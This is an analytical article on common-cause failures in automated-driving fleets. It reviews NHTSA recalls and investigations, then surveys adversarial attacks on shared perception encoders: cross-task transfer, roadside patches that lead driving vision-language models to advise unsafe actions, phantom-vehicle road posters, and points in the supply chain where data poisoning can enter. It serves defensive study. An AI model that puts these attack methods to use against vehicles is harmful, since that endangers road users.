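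The flood incident was mainly a planning failure, but the flaw behind it could still have caused a common-cause failure. The recall covers the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's automated driving system, so the newer generation had the same flaw as the older one.

### What a 100 per cent defect rate means

Waymo estimated in its report that 100 percent of the vehicles had the defect. The figure is often much lower for a mechanical part, because the defect may be limited to one bad batch from a supplier. A software flaw is in every car that runs the affected version.

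This does not mean that every car will crash. For a single trip,

P(failure) = P(the car meets the triggering condition) × P(it fails, given that it meets the condition)

The 100 per cent figure means only that every car in the recall has some chance of failing to stop when it meets a flooded fast road. Suppose that a car meets such a road on one trip in 100,000 and that the software fails to stop the car in half of those encounters. Then one trip in 200,000 ends in the water, although every car has the defect. That rate is an average over time. On a dry day the chance of meeting a flooded road is practically zero for the whole fleet, and during a storm it rises for every car in the city within the same hour.

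The size of a recall is the number of vehicles it covers, not the number that crashed, as Digital Trends points out in *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. A high completion rate for an over-the-air update shows only that the cars received it, not that it fixed the problem. In December 2023, for example, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles because the controls on its Autopilot driver assistance did not do enough to prevent misuse. Four months later, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy was adequate, after crashes in cars that already had it.

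### Tesla's cars in glare, fog and dust

The largest investigation of a possible perception failure concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars from model years 2016 to 2026. By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another.

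The investigation goes back to mid-2021, when Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Radar measures distance with radio waves, so glare does not affect it. Without radar, the driver is the main backup when a camera has a poor view, and has to know that the view is poor. To detect this, Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system" and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update. The defect NHTSA alleges is that this system fails to detect reduced visibility and to warn the driver appropriately.

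In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

In those crashes, the system failed to detect the other vehicle, and the safeguard that should have warned the driver also failed. Both depended on the same cameras. It is not clear from NHTSA's account whether they also shared an encoder, but glare that washes out an image can defeat even two separate networks. The crashes also can't be used to estimate the correlation r between the two kinds of miss, since they came to NHTSA's attention because both had failed. When the warning came in time, the driver probably braked and nobody filed a crash report.

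Tesla did not begin to develop an update to the degradation detection system until 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. It had reported the crash under the federal crash-reporting rules the day before. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. When NHTSA opened its engineering analysis, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

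Nine is also probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related. Dividing nine by the number of cars gives one known crash per 356,000 cars, but this figure is of little use without knowing how far the cars drove in fog or glare.

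In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. In several of them, NHTSA treats the safeguard as a learned classifier with its own weaknesses. It asked how large the training, validation and test datasets were for two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and how many examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked for the counts of correct and incorrect detections and the threshold at which the safeguard triggers. If fog was rare in a version's training data, every car with that version would have the same gap.

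NHTSA also asked what Tesla means by "regressions", a term that appears often in the company's internal documents. Engineers generally use it for cases that an older version handled correctly and a newer one gets wrong. The agency requested comparisons between versions and any validation in poor visibility from before and after Tesla removed radar. These could show whether removing radar made the cars worse at detecting vehicles in fog, which can't be determined from the crash reports alone.

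Tesla had already submitted a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and demanded the e-mails, test records and reports behind it. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a safety benefit in radar, but it does not show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

In 2024, a Tesla update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked Tesla why it made these changes and whether it had tested their effect on drivers. An update like this can weaken a safeguard in every car that receives it without changing the perception model.

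Digital Trends' October 2026 timeline of US investigations shows no recall resulting from EA26002. NHTSA is therefore investigating an alleged defect in the 3.2 million cars and has not made a final finding that the defect exists.

### When the driver is not watching either

Since 2024, Tesla's main driver-monitoring sensor has been a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the eyes. This suggests that a low sun can degrade road perception and driver monitoring at once, even if the two systems share no weights, by dazzling the road cameras and prompting the driver to put on sunglasses. NHTSA's summaries do not indicate whether this played a part in any of the nine crashes.

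A crash on 13 October 2026 may be a joint miss of this general kind. Just before midnight, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, which police had marked with cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car. Two officers were seriously injured. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD engaged. If the car's data confirm this, the road software failed to avoid a marked closure and the driver monitoring failed to deal with a sleeping driver. The driver's statement is the main evidence so far, and nobody has established what either system detected.

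### Needless braking in three Tesla functions

An older Tesla case comes closer to showing one weakness in several functions of the same car. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a four-year investigation of what drivers call phantom braking, in about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds on a fast road with no vehicle ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The braking happened under Traffic Aware Cruise Control, Autopilot and FSD.

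NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. A perception fault is a plausible explanation, because a camera-only system that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle has no radar reading to check against. But cruise control, Autopilot and FSD all control the car's speed, so the fault could instead lie in speed-control software they have in common. NHTSA treated the problem as separate from automatic emergency braking, which operates whether or not any of those three functions is on.

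NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, or one for every 27 cars, but no crashes. Publicity probably inflated some of the counts, since complaints to NHTSA rose and fell with news coverage and with the opening of the investigation. Tesla released two updates in February and March 2022, and reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case without requiring any action, but noted that this was not a finding that no defect exists.

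This kind of repair, which makes the software require more evidence before it brakes, will reduce reactions to shadows but may also make the car react too late to another car in fog. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and to describe any trade-offs, including changes in the rate of missed detections. Nothing published so far shows that such a trade-off contributed to the nine crashes.

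A third investigation concerned Actually Smart Summon, which moves a Tesla through a car park while its owner supervises by phone. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) covers about 2.6 million cars and 97 crashes, nearly all with minor damage. In two of the crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras, Summon did not detect the blockage, and the car hit a parked vehicle. Tesla released four updates in January 2025 to better detect blocked cameras. It later added a network that estimates which space around the car is occupied, and then added object detections from "a separate neural network".

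With both snow on a lens and glare, the car continued without detecting that its view was poor. This similarity alone does not establish that the two functions shared a model, because they may have used different software to check the cameras.

### Smoke and road works

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has made the clearest admission of a perception failure. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty cars drove into heavy smoke from a fire, in a lane that had not been closed off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away and then stopped, according to Zoox's report, as quoted in Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke*. Nobody was hurt.

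In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox says its software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations, particularly at active emergency scenes. One car at one fire revealed the defect, but the recall covered 105 vehicles, which Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) identifies as the whole fleet. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) gives the same number. TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that the remedy was an update that adds smoke detection.

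The affected software dates from 23 April 2026, but the date doesn't establish whether the fault was a regression. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), on the company's previous recall, shows that Zoox cars were on public roads with earlier software in 2025. That recall concerned cars that crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections. The earlier versions may have handled smoke better, but it is just as possible that they had the same gap and no car still ran them.

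Waymo reported more than one possible cause for its second recall of 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company reports that its cars could enter motorway construction zones and drive through at speed. One car did so in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, after failing to recognise ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active road works. Waymo attributes this to software that prioritised avoiding other hazards over avoiding the construction zone "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, again with a defect rate of 100 per cent.

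These thirteen events fell on three days out of 38, clustering one would expect from identical cars. The list is incomplete, since Waymo also refers to "other events". The cars may also have had the same outdated information about closures, which would be a shared cause outside the perception model.

Waymo restricted motorway driving the day after the Bay Area events. It began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them a higher priority and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one, so it addresses both perception and planning. The company also changed its procedures for planned road works and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered a zone.

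This partly supports the argument that a shared flaw is quick to repair. A company that owns its whole fleet could take the cars off motorways within a day and repair them all in six weeks. But seven cars had already entered the road works on a single day. An earlier restriction, which Waymo introduced after the Phoenix events and lifted once it had other measures in place, had not prevented this.

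### Cars that stopped together

The most visible fleet failures have been stoppages, and perception was probably not the main cause of either of the two best known. On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars froze and caused traffic jams. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports Waymo's explanation that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car occasionally requests confirmation before proceeding. Waymo said its cars had handled 7,000 dark signals successfully and promised a fleet-wide update.

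The cars probably sent these requests to remote staff, and if so, the harm came from too many arriving at once. If staff can answer ten requests a minute and five arrive, hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises arrivals to 40 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute, and after five minutes the newest request is 150th in line and waits 15 minutes. A rule that is cautious for one car can block streets when hundreds of cars follow it at once. This account of the cause comes from Waymo, and a regulator's finding would be stronger evidence.

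On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan, reportedly because they lost communication. A car may be designed to stop when it loses contact with its control centre, in which case a failure at the centre will stop every car in the city. But this explanation comes from news reports rather than a published investigation, so a software fault in the cars remains possible.

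Either stoppage looks to a bystander like one caused by a shared perception model, because identical cars stop on the same day. Different perception models would not have helped if every car still depended on the same control centre.

### The cases by origin

The table also includes the Zoox lane-line recall and an earlier Waymo recall (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*). The Waymo software had given too much priority to moving out of other vehicles' way, which led to twelve traffic citations but no collisions.

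| Origin | Case | Stated or alleged cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Zoox in smoke, 2026 (105 cars) | Software may not detect heavy smoke | Update that adds smoke detection |
| Perception (alleged) | Tesla FSD in poor visibility (3,203,754 cars under investigation) | Safeguard fails to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver | Partial update; no recall listed by October 2026 |
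| Perception (probable) | Tesla needless braking (695,000 cars) | No official cause; some data match the removal of radar | Two updates in 2022 |
| Perception | Tesla Summon with snow on the cameras (two crashes; 2,585,000 cars covered) | Undetected camera blockage | Four updates in January 2025 |
| Perception and planning | Waymo in construction zones, 2026 (3,871 cars) | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both | Motorway restrictions, then new software |
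| Planning | Waymo on flooded roads, 2026 (3,791 cars) | Car detects water and slows but may not stop | New maps and weather limits; final remedy in development in May 2026 |
| Planning | Waymo priorities, 2025 | Too much priority to moving out of other vehicles' way | New software |
| Unclear | Zoox lane-line crossings, 2025 | Unnecessary crossings near intersections | New software |
| Operating rules and communication | Waymo in the San Francisco power cut, 2025 | Requests for confirmation at dark signals, by Waymo's account | Fleet-wide update |
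| Communication (press accounts) | Apollo Go in Wuhan, 2026 (at least 100 cars) | Lost communication | Not established |

Only the Zoox recall clearly shows a perception weakness shared by a whole fleet, because the company itself reports the missing detection and fixed it in every car. The construction-zone recall partly shows such a weakness, most clearly in Phoenix, where Waymo says its cars did not recognise the closure signs. The FSD investigation will probably be another example if NHTSA confirms its concerns, since the same pattern recurs across several crashes.

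It is harder to show that errors in different functions came from a shared perception model. Phantom braking is the best candidate because the same symptom appeared under three functions and plausibly began with one change of sensors. But without knowing how the software is built, one cannot tell whether the cause was a shared encoder or a shared speed controller. No case here establishes that one learned encoder caused errors in two different functions, or in both a driving function and driver monitoring. The flood and the two stoppages only resemble a shared perception failure.

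### No sign of an attack

None of these companies or agencies has publicly attributed a failure in a production fleet to an adversarial input or poisoned training data. The known triggers are ordinary, such as smoke, snow, sunlight, cones and a power cut.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because recall reports are unlikely to reveal an attack. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank in both of its 2026 recalls. To rule out poisoning, investigators would have to examine the training data. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for a small sample of that data, ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the visibility safeguard. A sample that size may show careless labelling, but it would almost certainly miss a few hundred altered images among millions.

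## Does an input that fools one function fool the others?

Researchers have no confirmed attack on a production fleet to study, so they use experiments to learn how many tasks and models an adversarial input can fool. They alter an image until a model fails at one task, then test it on other tasks or other models. If the image causes failures there too, they call this attack transfer. Some altered images ruin performance on every task that depends on the attacked encoder, while others hardly affect a model closely related to the attacked one.

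### How a small change reaches every head

An attack is roughly training in reverse: the attacker leaves the model's parameters alone and changes the image to raise the loss. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, state the attacker's problem for a single task c as

maximise L_c(x_adv, y_c), subject to ‖x_adv − x‖_p ≤ r

Here x is the original image, x_adv is the altered one and y_c is the correct answer. The bound r limits how far the two images may differ. With the common choice p = ∞, no colour value may change by more than r. Researchers often set r between 4 and 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change people barely notice. With patches and posters, the attacker may instead change the pixels freely, but only within one area.

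Many small changes like these can add up to a large effect. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose that each value runs from 0 to 1 and that the attacker may change it by 8/255, or about 0.031. Suppose also that the loss rises or falls by 0.001 for each unit of change in any one value. Random changes of this size mostly cancel out and alter the loss by about 0.01. If the attacker chooses the direction of every change to raise the loss, it rises by about 4.7. With cross-entropy, that lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to less than 0.01. Real networks are not linear, so most attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

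The heads receive only the encoder's features, so the altered image affects them through the shift Δ that it causes in those features. If h_c is the gradient of task c's loss with respect to the features, then for a small shift

change in L_c ≈ h_c · Δ

For example, suppose an attack on segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a category such as road or vehicle, shifts three features by Δ = (2, −1, 0). The segmentation head has h = (3, −1, 0), so its loss rises by h · Δ = 7. A detection head with h = (1, 0, 4) also uses the first feature, so its loss rises by 2 although the attack did not target it. A head with h = (0, 0, 5) depends only on the third feature, so its loss stays the same. Whether a higher loss leads to a wrong output depends on the head's original margin.

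An adversarial input exploits weaknesses that the model already has, so it works on a network that nobody has tampered with, unlike a backdoor trigger, which someone must plant during training.

### An attack on Valeo's four-task network

*Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sobh, Hamed and colleagues, 2021) measured how an attack on one task affected the others, using a version of the surround-view network from Ravi Kumar's thesis. Kumar was a co-author, and most of the team worked at Valeo. They kept four of the six tasks: estimating distance, segmenting images, marking moving objects, and detecting objects such as pedestrians and traffic lights. All four tasks shared one ResNet18 encoder, a small and now dated design. The team trained the network on about 8,000 images from WoodScape, a public driving dataset, and attacked 100 random test images.

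They attacked each task in four ways, over 50 steps. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's parameters and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs, and has to estimate which changes help by testing many slightly different copies of an image. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted one must cause a particular error, such as making near objects appear far away.

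The table shows the untargeted white-box results. The percentages are changes from the network's score on unaltered images. The distance column measures error against the network's own output on the unaltered image, so it would be zero without an attack.

| Attacked task | Distance error | Segmentation | Motion | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.126 | −14.0% | −3.1% | −13.4% |
| Segmentation | 0.032 | −86.8% | −5.0% | −37.6% |
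| Motion | 0.018 | −11.1% | −25.9% | −18.9% |
| Detection | 0.012 | −5.1% | −2.1% | −39.8% |

The attack on segmentation lowered detection by 37.6 per cent, almost as much as the attack aimed at detection itself (39.8 per cent). Attacking detection lowered segmentation by only 5.1 per cent, an imbalance that a diagram of the network would not have shown. One possible reason is that spoiling segmentation requires disturbing features across the whole image, whereas Sobh and colleagues' attack on detection targeted only the confidence scores of detected objects.

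Motion detection seems to have held up well, mainly because the team altered only one of the two successive frames that the motion head compares. A real object beside the road would appear in both frames, so the 5.0 per cent figure is weak evidence of how motion detection would perform against one.

Detection may have suffered partly because it is sensitive to any change in the image. When the team slightly blurred unaltered images, detection fell by 34.3 per cent, compared with 4.4 for segmentation and 2.6 for motion. In one black-box attack on motion, detection fell by 34.7 per cent and motion by only 13.9. That pattern is hard to attribute to features that the two tasks share. The white-box changes were much smaller and more localised than the black-box ones, so general image damage is a less likely explanation for the 37.6 per cent fall. A test with random noise of the same strength would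 have settled the point.

The team also tried blurring as a defence, which reduced the loss in segmentation from 86.8 to 14.2 per cent, but the loss in detection only from 37.6 to 30.1. When the attack targeted distance, blurring increased the loss in detection from 13.4 to 25.5 per cent. A filter in front of a shared encoder affects every head, so engineers cannot judge it by the task it is meant to protect alone.

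The team tested only digital attacks, feeding altered pixels straight into the network without passing them through a lens, and left physical attacks for later work. They also did not run the same altered images through four networks with separate encoders. If detection had fallen by 30 per cent there too, sharing the encoder would explain only a small part of the damage. The experiment therefore shows that damage spreads within a network that has a shared encoder, but not how much of it separate encoders would have prevented.

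### Why training on several tasks can also help

Mao and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a network trained on several tasks is harder to attack. They also suggested that if someone attacks one of two tasks, the car can still rely on the other to prevent an accident. The fall in detection at Valeo is a reason to doubt this suggestion but does not contradict their measurements.

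Their theorem concerns an attacker who tries to raise the average loss of M tasks at once. A change that harms one task may do nothing for another, so the tasks' gradients partly cancel in the average. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, their formula makes the network's vulnerability proportional to

√[(1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M]

With four unrelated tasks, vulnerability is half that of a single task. At ρ = 0.5 it is 79 per cent of the single-task level, and at ρ = 1 the extra tasks give no protection. The expression 1 + (M − 1)ρ has the same form as the one in the variance of a fleet's daily failures. The result holds only for very small changes to the image and assumes that all the gradients have a mean of zero and a similar size.

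The theorem does not cover an attack on one task alone, so Mao and colleagues tested that separately. They trained 110 networks on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor images, each on a main task and one additional task, and attacked the main task. In 90 of the networks, the main task was more robust than in a network trained on it alone, and the average improvement across all 110 pairs was about 10 per cent. The effect ranged from a 59 per cent improvement to a 17 per cent deterioration, depending on which tasks were combined, as accuracy did on the AIDE dataset.

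A multitask network can be more robust than a single-task one and still be very weak against attack. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, a single-task network's segmentation overlap fell from 48.6 to 10.2 per cent under a 100-step attack, while one of the multitask networks scored 11.2 per cent. Adding attacked images to the training data helped much more. A two-task network trained this way scored about 22 per cent under the same attack, although its score on unaltered images was about five points lower.

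The two findings are compatible because both studies attacked segmentation but measured different effects. Mao and colleagues measured the damage to segmentation itself, in networks with and without other tasks, while Sobh and colleagues measured the damage to detection in one network. As an invented example, joint training could reduce the damage to the attacked task from 90 to 85 per cent while raising the damage to another task from 5 to 35 per cent.

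If two tasks' gradients point in similar directions (a high correlation ρ), an attack on one also raises the loss of the other, and training on both gives little protection against an attack on both. Little damage spreads, and the protection is greater, when the gradients are unrelated. A carmaker could measure ρ for its own network without building an attack, by computing the gradient of each task's loss on the same images. When one function serves as a backup for another, how much an attack on one harms the other matters more than how robust either is alone.

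### Models built on the same base

Many models share only a pretrained base. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked such bases without using any information about the tasks built on them. They targeted vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention weights to determine how much each patch draws on the others. The attack changes the image so that the new weights overlap as little as possible with the original ones, which makes the model rely on patches to which it had given little weight. It also pushes the final features away from their original values.

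One study tested an attack on DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, with small heads added for segmentation and depth estimation. Segmentation overlap fell from 0.420 to 0.008, slightly lower than with an attack designed for segmentation. The error in estimated depth tripled, from 0.49 to 1.46, although an attack that used the depth head raised it to 2.60. The two tests used different image collections, so no altered image was scored on both tasks. But the same altered image should disturb both, because the attack uses no information about the task. In another test, images altered to attack the encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, also ruined the captions of BLIP-2, a larger system built on that encoder.

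The attack hardly worked on models with other encoders. On a collection of captioned photographs, it made CLIP fail to pick a correct caption for about 99 per cent of images. It caused failures in only 2.4 per cent of cases on ALBEF, 5.5 per cent on TCL, and 6.4 per cent on a version of CLIP with a different type of encoder.

Fine-tuning also seems to make attacks transfer less well between functions. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from UV-M3TL's, compared CLIP with DenseCLIP, an object detector fine-tuned from it. An attack on CLIP reduced its success at finding the right text by 99.8 per cent but the detector's accuracy by only 15.8 per cent. An attack on the detector reduced its accuracy to zero but CLIP's by only 9.0 per cent. The 15.8 and 9.0 per cent figures do not support the abstract's claim that attacks made on detectors and segmenters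 often transfer better. An attack that simply combined the two models' losses reduced CLIP's accuracy by only 15.7 per cent, because the detector's gradient dominated.

An attack designed for both models did much better. It first disturbed the detector, using three quarters of the permitted change, and then used the rest on CLIP. Within the same limit of 8 on the scale of 255, it reduced the detector's accuracy by 78.8 per cent and CLIP's by 99.5 per cent. However, the attacker needs the gradients of both models, so this result does not show transfer to an unknown model. The low ordinary transfer is reassuring for a carmaker with several functions fine-tuned from one public base, but not if someone obtains the fine-tuned versions as well.

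The two papers' results probably differ in part because of how much the encoder changed during fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier multitask attacks on CLIP's relatives to small differences in weights and architecture. But the attacks also differed, since Silva and colleagues targeted the features, which any head must use, while Liu and colleagues' basic attack targeted one task's output. An attack on CLIP's features might have harmed the detector more.

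Low transfer can also reflect a weak attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred attack methods under the same conditions, with a limit of 16 out of 255. A basic iterative attack on a ResNet-50 classifier fooled that model 99.6 per cent of the time and seven other standard models between 7.5 and 36.5 per cent of the time. A more elaborate method, GRA, fooled the original model slightly less often, at 97.5 per cent, but fooled the other seven between 46.3 and 84.6 per cent of the time. The basic attack apparently fits the peculiarities of one model too closely. A carmaker that tests its networks only with basic attacks will therefore overestimate how independent they are.

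These transfer losses do not apply within a fleet, because an attacker who extracts the model from one car has the model in every car with the same software version. The relevant figure is the success rate on the attacked model itself, which was close to 100 per cent in most of these digital tests. Transfer rates matter when the attacker does not know the model or wants one object to work on several brands of car.

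### One roadside patch, three driving models

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) examine the case of several brands in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They tested three vision-language models (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD), which combine an image encoder with a language model and give driving advice in words. In the CARLA driving simulator, they placed an adversarial patch on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and on a motorway billboard. They counted an attack as successful in a given frame if the model recommended the unsafe action the attacker wanted, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian.

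The table gives the success rates at the crossing in per cent.

| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

Fernandez and colleagues report mean transfer rates of 0.815 at the crossing and 0.833 on the motorway. They define the transfer rate as a patch's success rate on the new model divided by its success rate on the model it was made for. The Dolphins patch, for example, has a transfer rate to OmniDrive of 58.3 / 76.0, or 0.77. The plain success rate of transferred patches is lower, averaging about 65 per cent at the crossing and 67 per cent on the motorway.

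One of the published transfer rates does not fit the definition. LeapVAD's patch succeeded slightly more often on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD, so its transfer rate should be 72.1 / 71.7, or 1.01. The published figure of 0.85 comes from dividing by OmniDrive's own 84.4 instead. The motorway results contain the same error. Correcting both raises the means to about 0.84 and 0.85, which does not change the conclusion.

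A bigger problem is that the reported results don't show how much of the effect the patches caused. The team recorded how often the models gave unsafe advice with no patch present, but their results tables omit those rates, and they describe no test with an ordinary advertisement. The samples are also small, with five trials of 8 to 12 frames for each pairing. Even if the frames were independent, the standard error would be about seven percentage points, so most of the differences between pairings could be due to chance.

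That also weakens the explanation Fernandez and colleagues favour, that the attack transferred well because the models have similar image encoders. They group Dolphins with LeapVAD as models that use CLIP-based encoders, but their own comparison of the three systems lists a different encoder for each. LeapVAD's patch also worked better on OmniDrive, which is outside that group, than on Dolphins. The results do show that using different models did not prevent the attack in this simulation. It is still unclear whether the models shared a learned weakness or were simply distracted by a large, strange picture.

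### Posters on the road surface

A study of a related attack had better controls. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) made posters that resemble ordinary road surface but cause a 3D object detector to report a vehicle that is not there. They tested six detectors, combining three designs with two types of encoder, on 2,000 digital placements each. The detectors reported a false vehicle within two metres of the poster in 37.3 to 62.6 per cent of cases, compared with at most 1.5 per cent when there was no poster.

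They also tried an ordinary picture of a car, laid flat on the road. It fooled one detector in 45.1 per cent of cases, nearly as often as the adversarial poster did (49.1 per cent), so an innocent picture on the road might fool that detector by accident. On another detector, the picture worked in only 6.3 per cent of cases and the poster in 44.5 per cent.

Transfer between the detectors was mostly weak, but better where they had the same type of encoder. Posters made for one detector worked on a second in 25.5 per cent of cases when both used a Swin Transformer encoder, and in 10.5 per cent when the second used ResNet50. In the worst case the rate was 2.4 per cent, barely above the rate with no poster. These tests left out a step that adapts each poster to its scene, because the step requires access to the target model. The 25.5 per cent result is relatively strong, since without this step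 posters reached only 23.4 per cent even on one of the models for which the team had made them. Sharing an encoder design seems to have helped transfer even though the detectors did not share a trained encoder.

A known attack is easier to stop. An earlier, more conspicuous poster worked on one detector in 91 per cent of cases, but brief retraining on images containing such posters cut the success rate to below 2 per cent. The road-like posters still worked in about 20 per cent of cases after similar retraining, probably because they vary more. A company could therefore quickly protect a whole fleet against one known object, but not necessarily against a new one.

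### How far these results apply to production cars

Wang and colleagues also printed a poster and filmed it with a test platform of their own. The poster worked in 49.4 per cent of cases in sunlight, 28.3 per cent in shade and 19.5 per cent indoors. They did not test it in rain or at night, but expect it to do poorly in both. Colour matters a great deal because the pattern has to resemble asphalt, and both printing and lighting change the colour.

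This is the only one of these attacks carried out with a physical object, and it did not involve a production car. The team had trained the detector for its own camera, because such detectors depend on the camera's geometry. An attacker targeting a commercial car would have to deal with unknown weights, an unknown camera and any additional sensors.

The software that uses the detections adds another obstacle. As Wang and colleagues note, a driving system will probably treat an object that appears in only one or two frames as noise. Suppose a car brakes only after three detections in a row. If frames were independent, a poster that works in 49.4 per cent of frames would work in all three frames of a particular run 12 per cent of the time. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a poster that works in one will often work in the next, and the true figure lies between 12 and 49 per cent.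 A car also records many frames as it approaches, which creates several chances for three detections in a row. Success rates per frame are therefore a poor guide to how often a car would brake.

The consequences also depend on which functions use the detector. If emergency braking and adaptive cruise control both take their list of vehicles from it, one falsely detected vehicle affects both. A monitor that compares the detector's output with the output of another task might detect the conflict, unless the poster has fooled that task too.

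### Road posters and the cabin camera

Segmentation and detection in Valeo's network process the same image, so one altered image reaches both. But road perception and driver monitoring use different cameras, so a poster on the road never appears in the cabin camera's image. Even if both functions use identical encoder weights, the poster changes the features computed from the road image but not those computed from the driver's face.

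Knowledge of a common weakness can spread between the two functions. Silva and colleagues' attack requires access to the encoder but no knowledge of the head. Someone who finds out which public encoder a car's road functions use could search at home for changes to pictures of a driver that disturb it. The attack would still require a second, different object inside the car, which would have to work at close range and often in infrared light, where the colours of a printed pattern may be lost.

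The most plausible attacker on driver monitoring is the driver. Some drivers want to silence the warnings to watch the road, and they have far more access to the cabin than a stranger with a poster. They don't intend to cause a crash, but defeating the monitoring could be more dangerous than a poster, which affects a car for only a few seconds. A driver who defeats the monitoring for a whole trip has no safeguard against any error the car makes in perceiving the road on that trip, whether or not someone caused the error on purpose.

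None of the experiments described here attacked a driver-monitoring network. The closest task in Wang and colleagues' 2026 review is face recognition, for which researchers have developed attacks that transfer between models, including some that use make-up. Face recognition identifies people, while driver monitoring tracks gaze, eyelids and head position, so successful attacks on face recognition are only weak evidence that similar attacks would work on driver monitoring.

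In networks that mix road and cabin features, such as MMTL-UniAD, a poster visible only to the road cameras could still change the driver-behaviour output. Accuracy on ordinary clips does not measure how strong this effect is. A researcher could do so by altering the three road views, leaving the cabin, face and body images unchanged, and counting how often the driver-behaviour output changes.

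## How does poisoned data reach every function?

Someone who can tamper with a model's training can create a weakness instead of having to find one, as an attacker with a poster does. The carmaker itself will then install that weakness in every car. With a shared model, the tampering may have happened years earlier, at a company the carmaker has never dealt with.

### Where tampering can enter

Suppose a supplier builds one perception model for several functions. It downloads an encoder that another company pretrained on public images, and it buys driving recordings to add to its own. A labelling program marks the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in the recordings. The supplier then fine-tunes the encoder, trains a head for each function and delivers the finished weights. Someone could tamper with the data or the model at every one of these steps.

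| Step | Who could tamper | What the tampering could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public or purchased images for pretraining | Anyone whose pictures the collectors copy; a dishonest seller | Every model built on the encoder |
| Pretrained encoder | Its publisher; a third party who uploads an altered copy | Every function and company that uses it |
| Driving data for fine-tuning | A seller, an employee, an intruder | The functions trained on those data |
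| Labels | A labelling contractor; the supplier of the labelling program | Every function that learns from the labels |
| Finished weights | An employee or intruder with access to the update system | Every car that installs the file |

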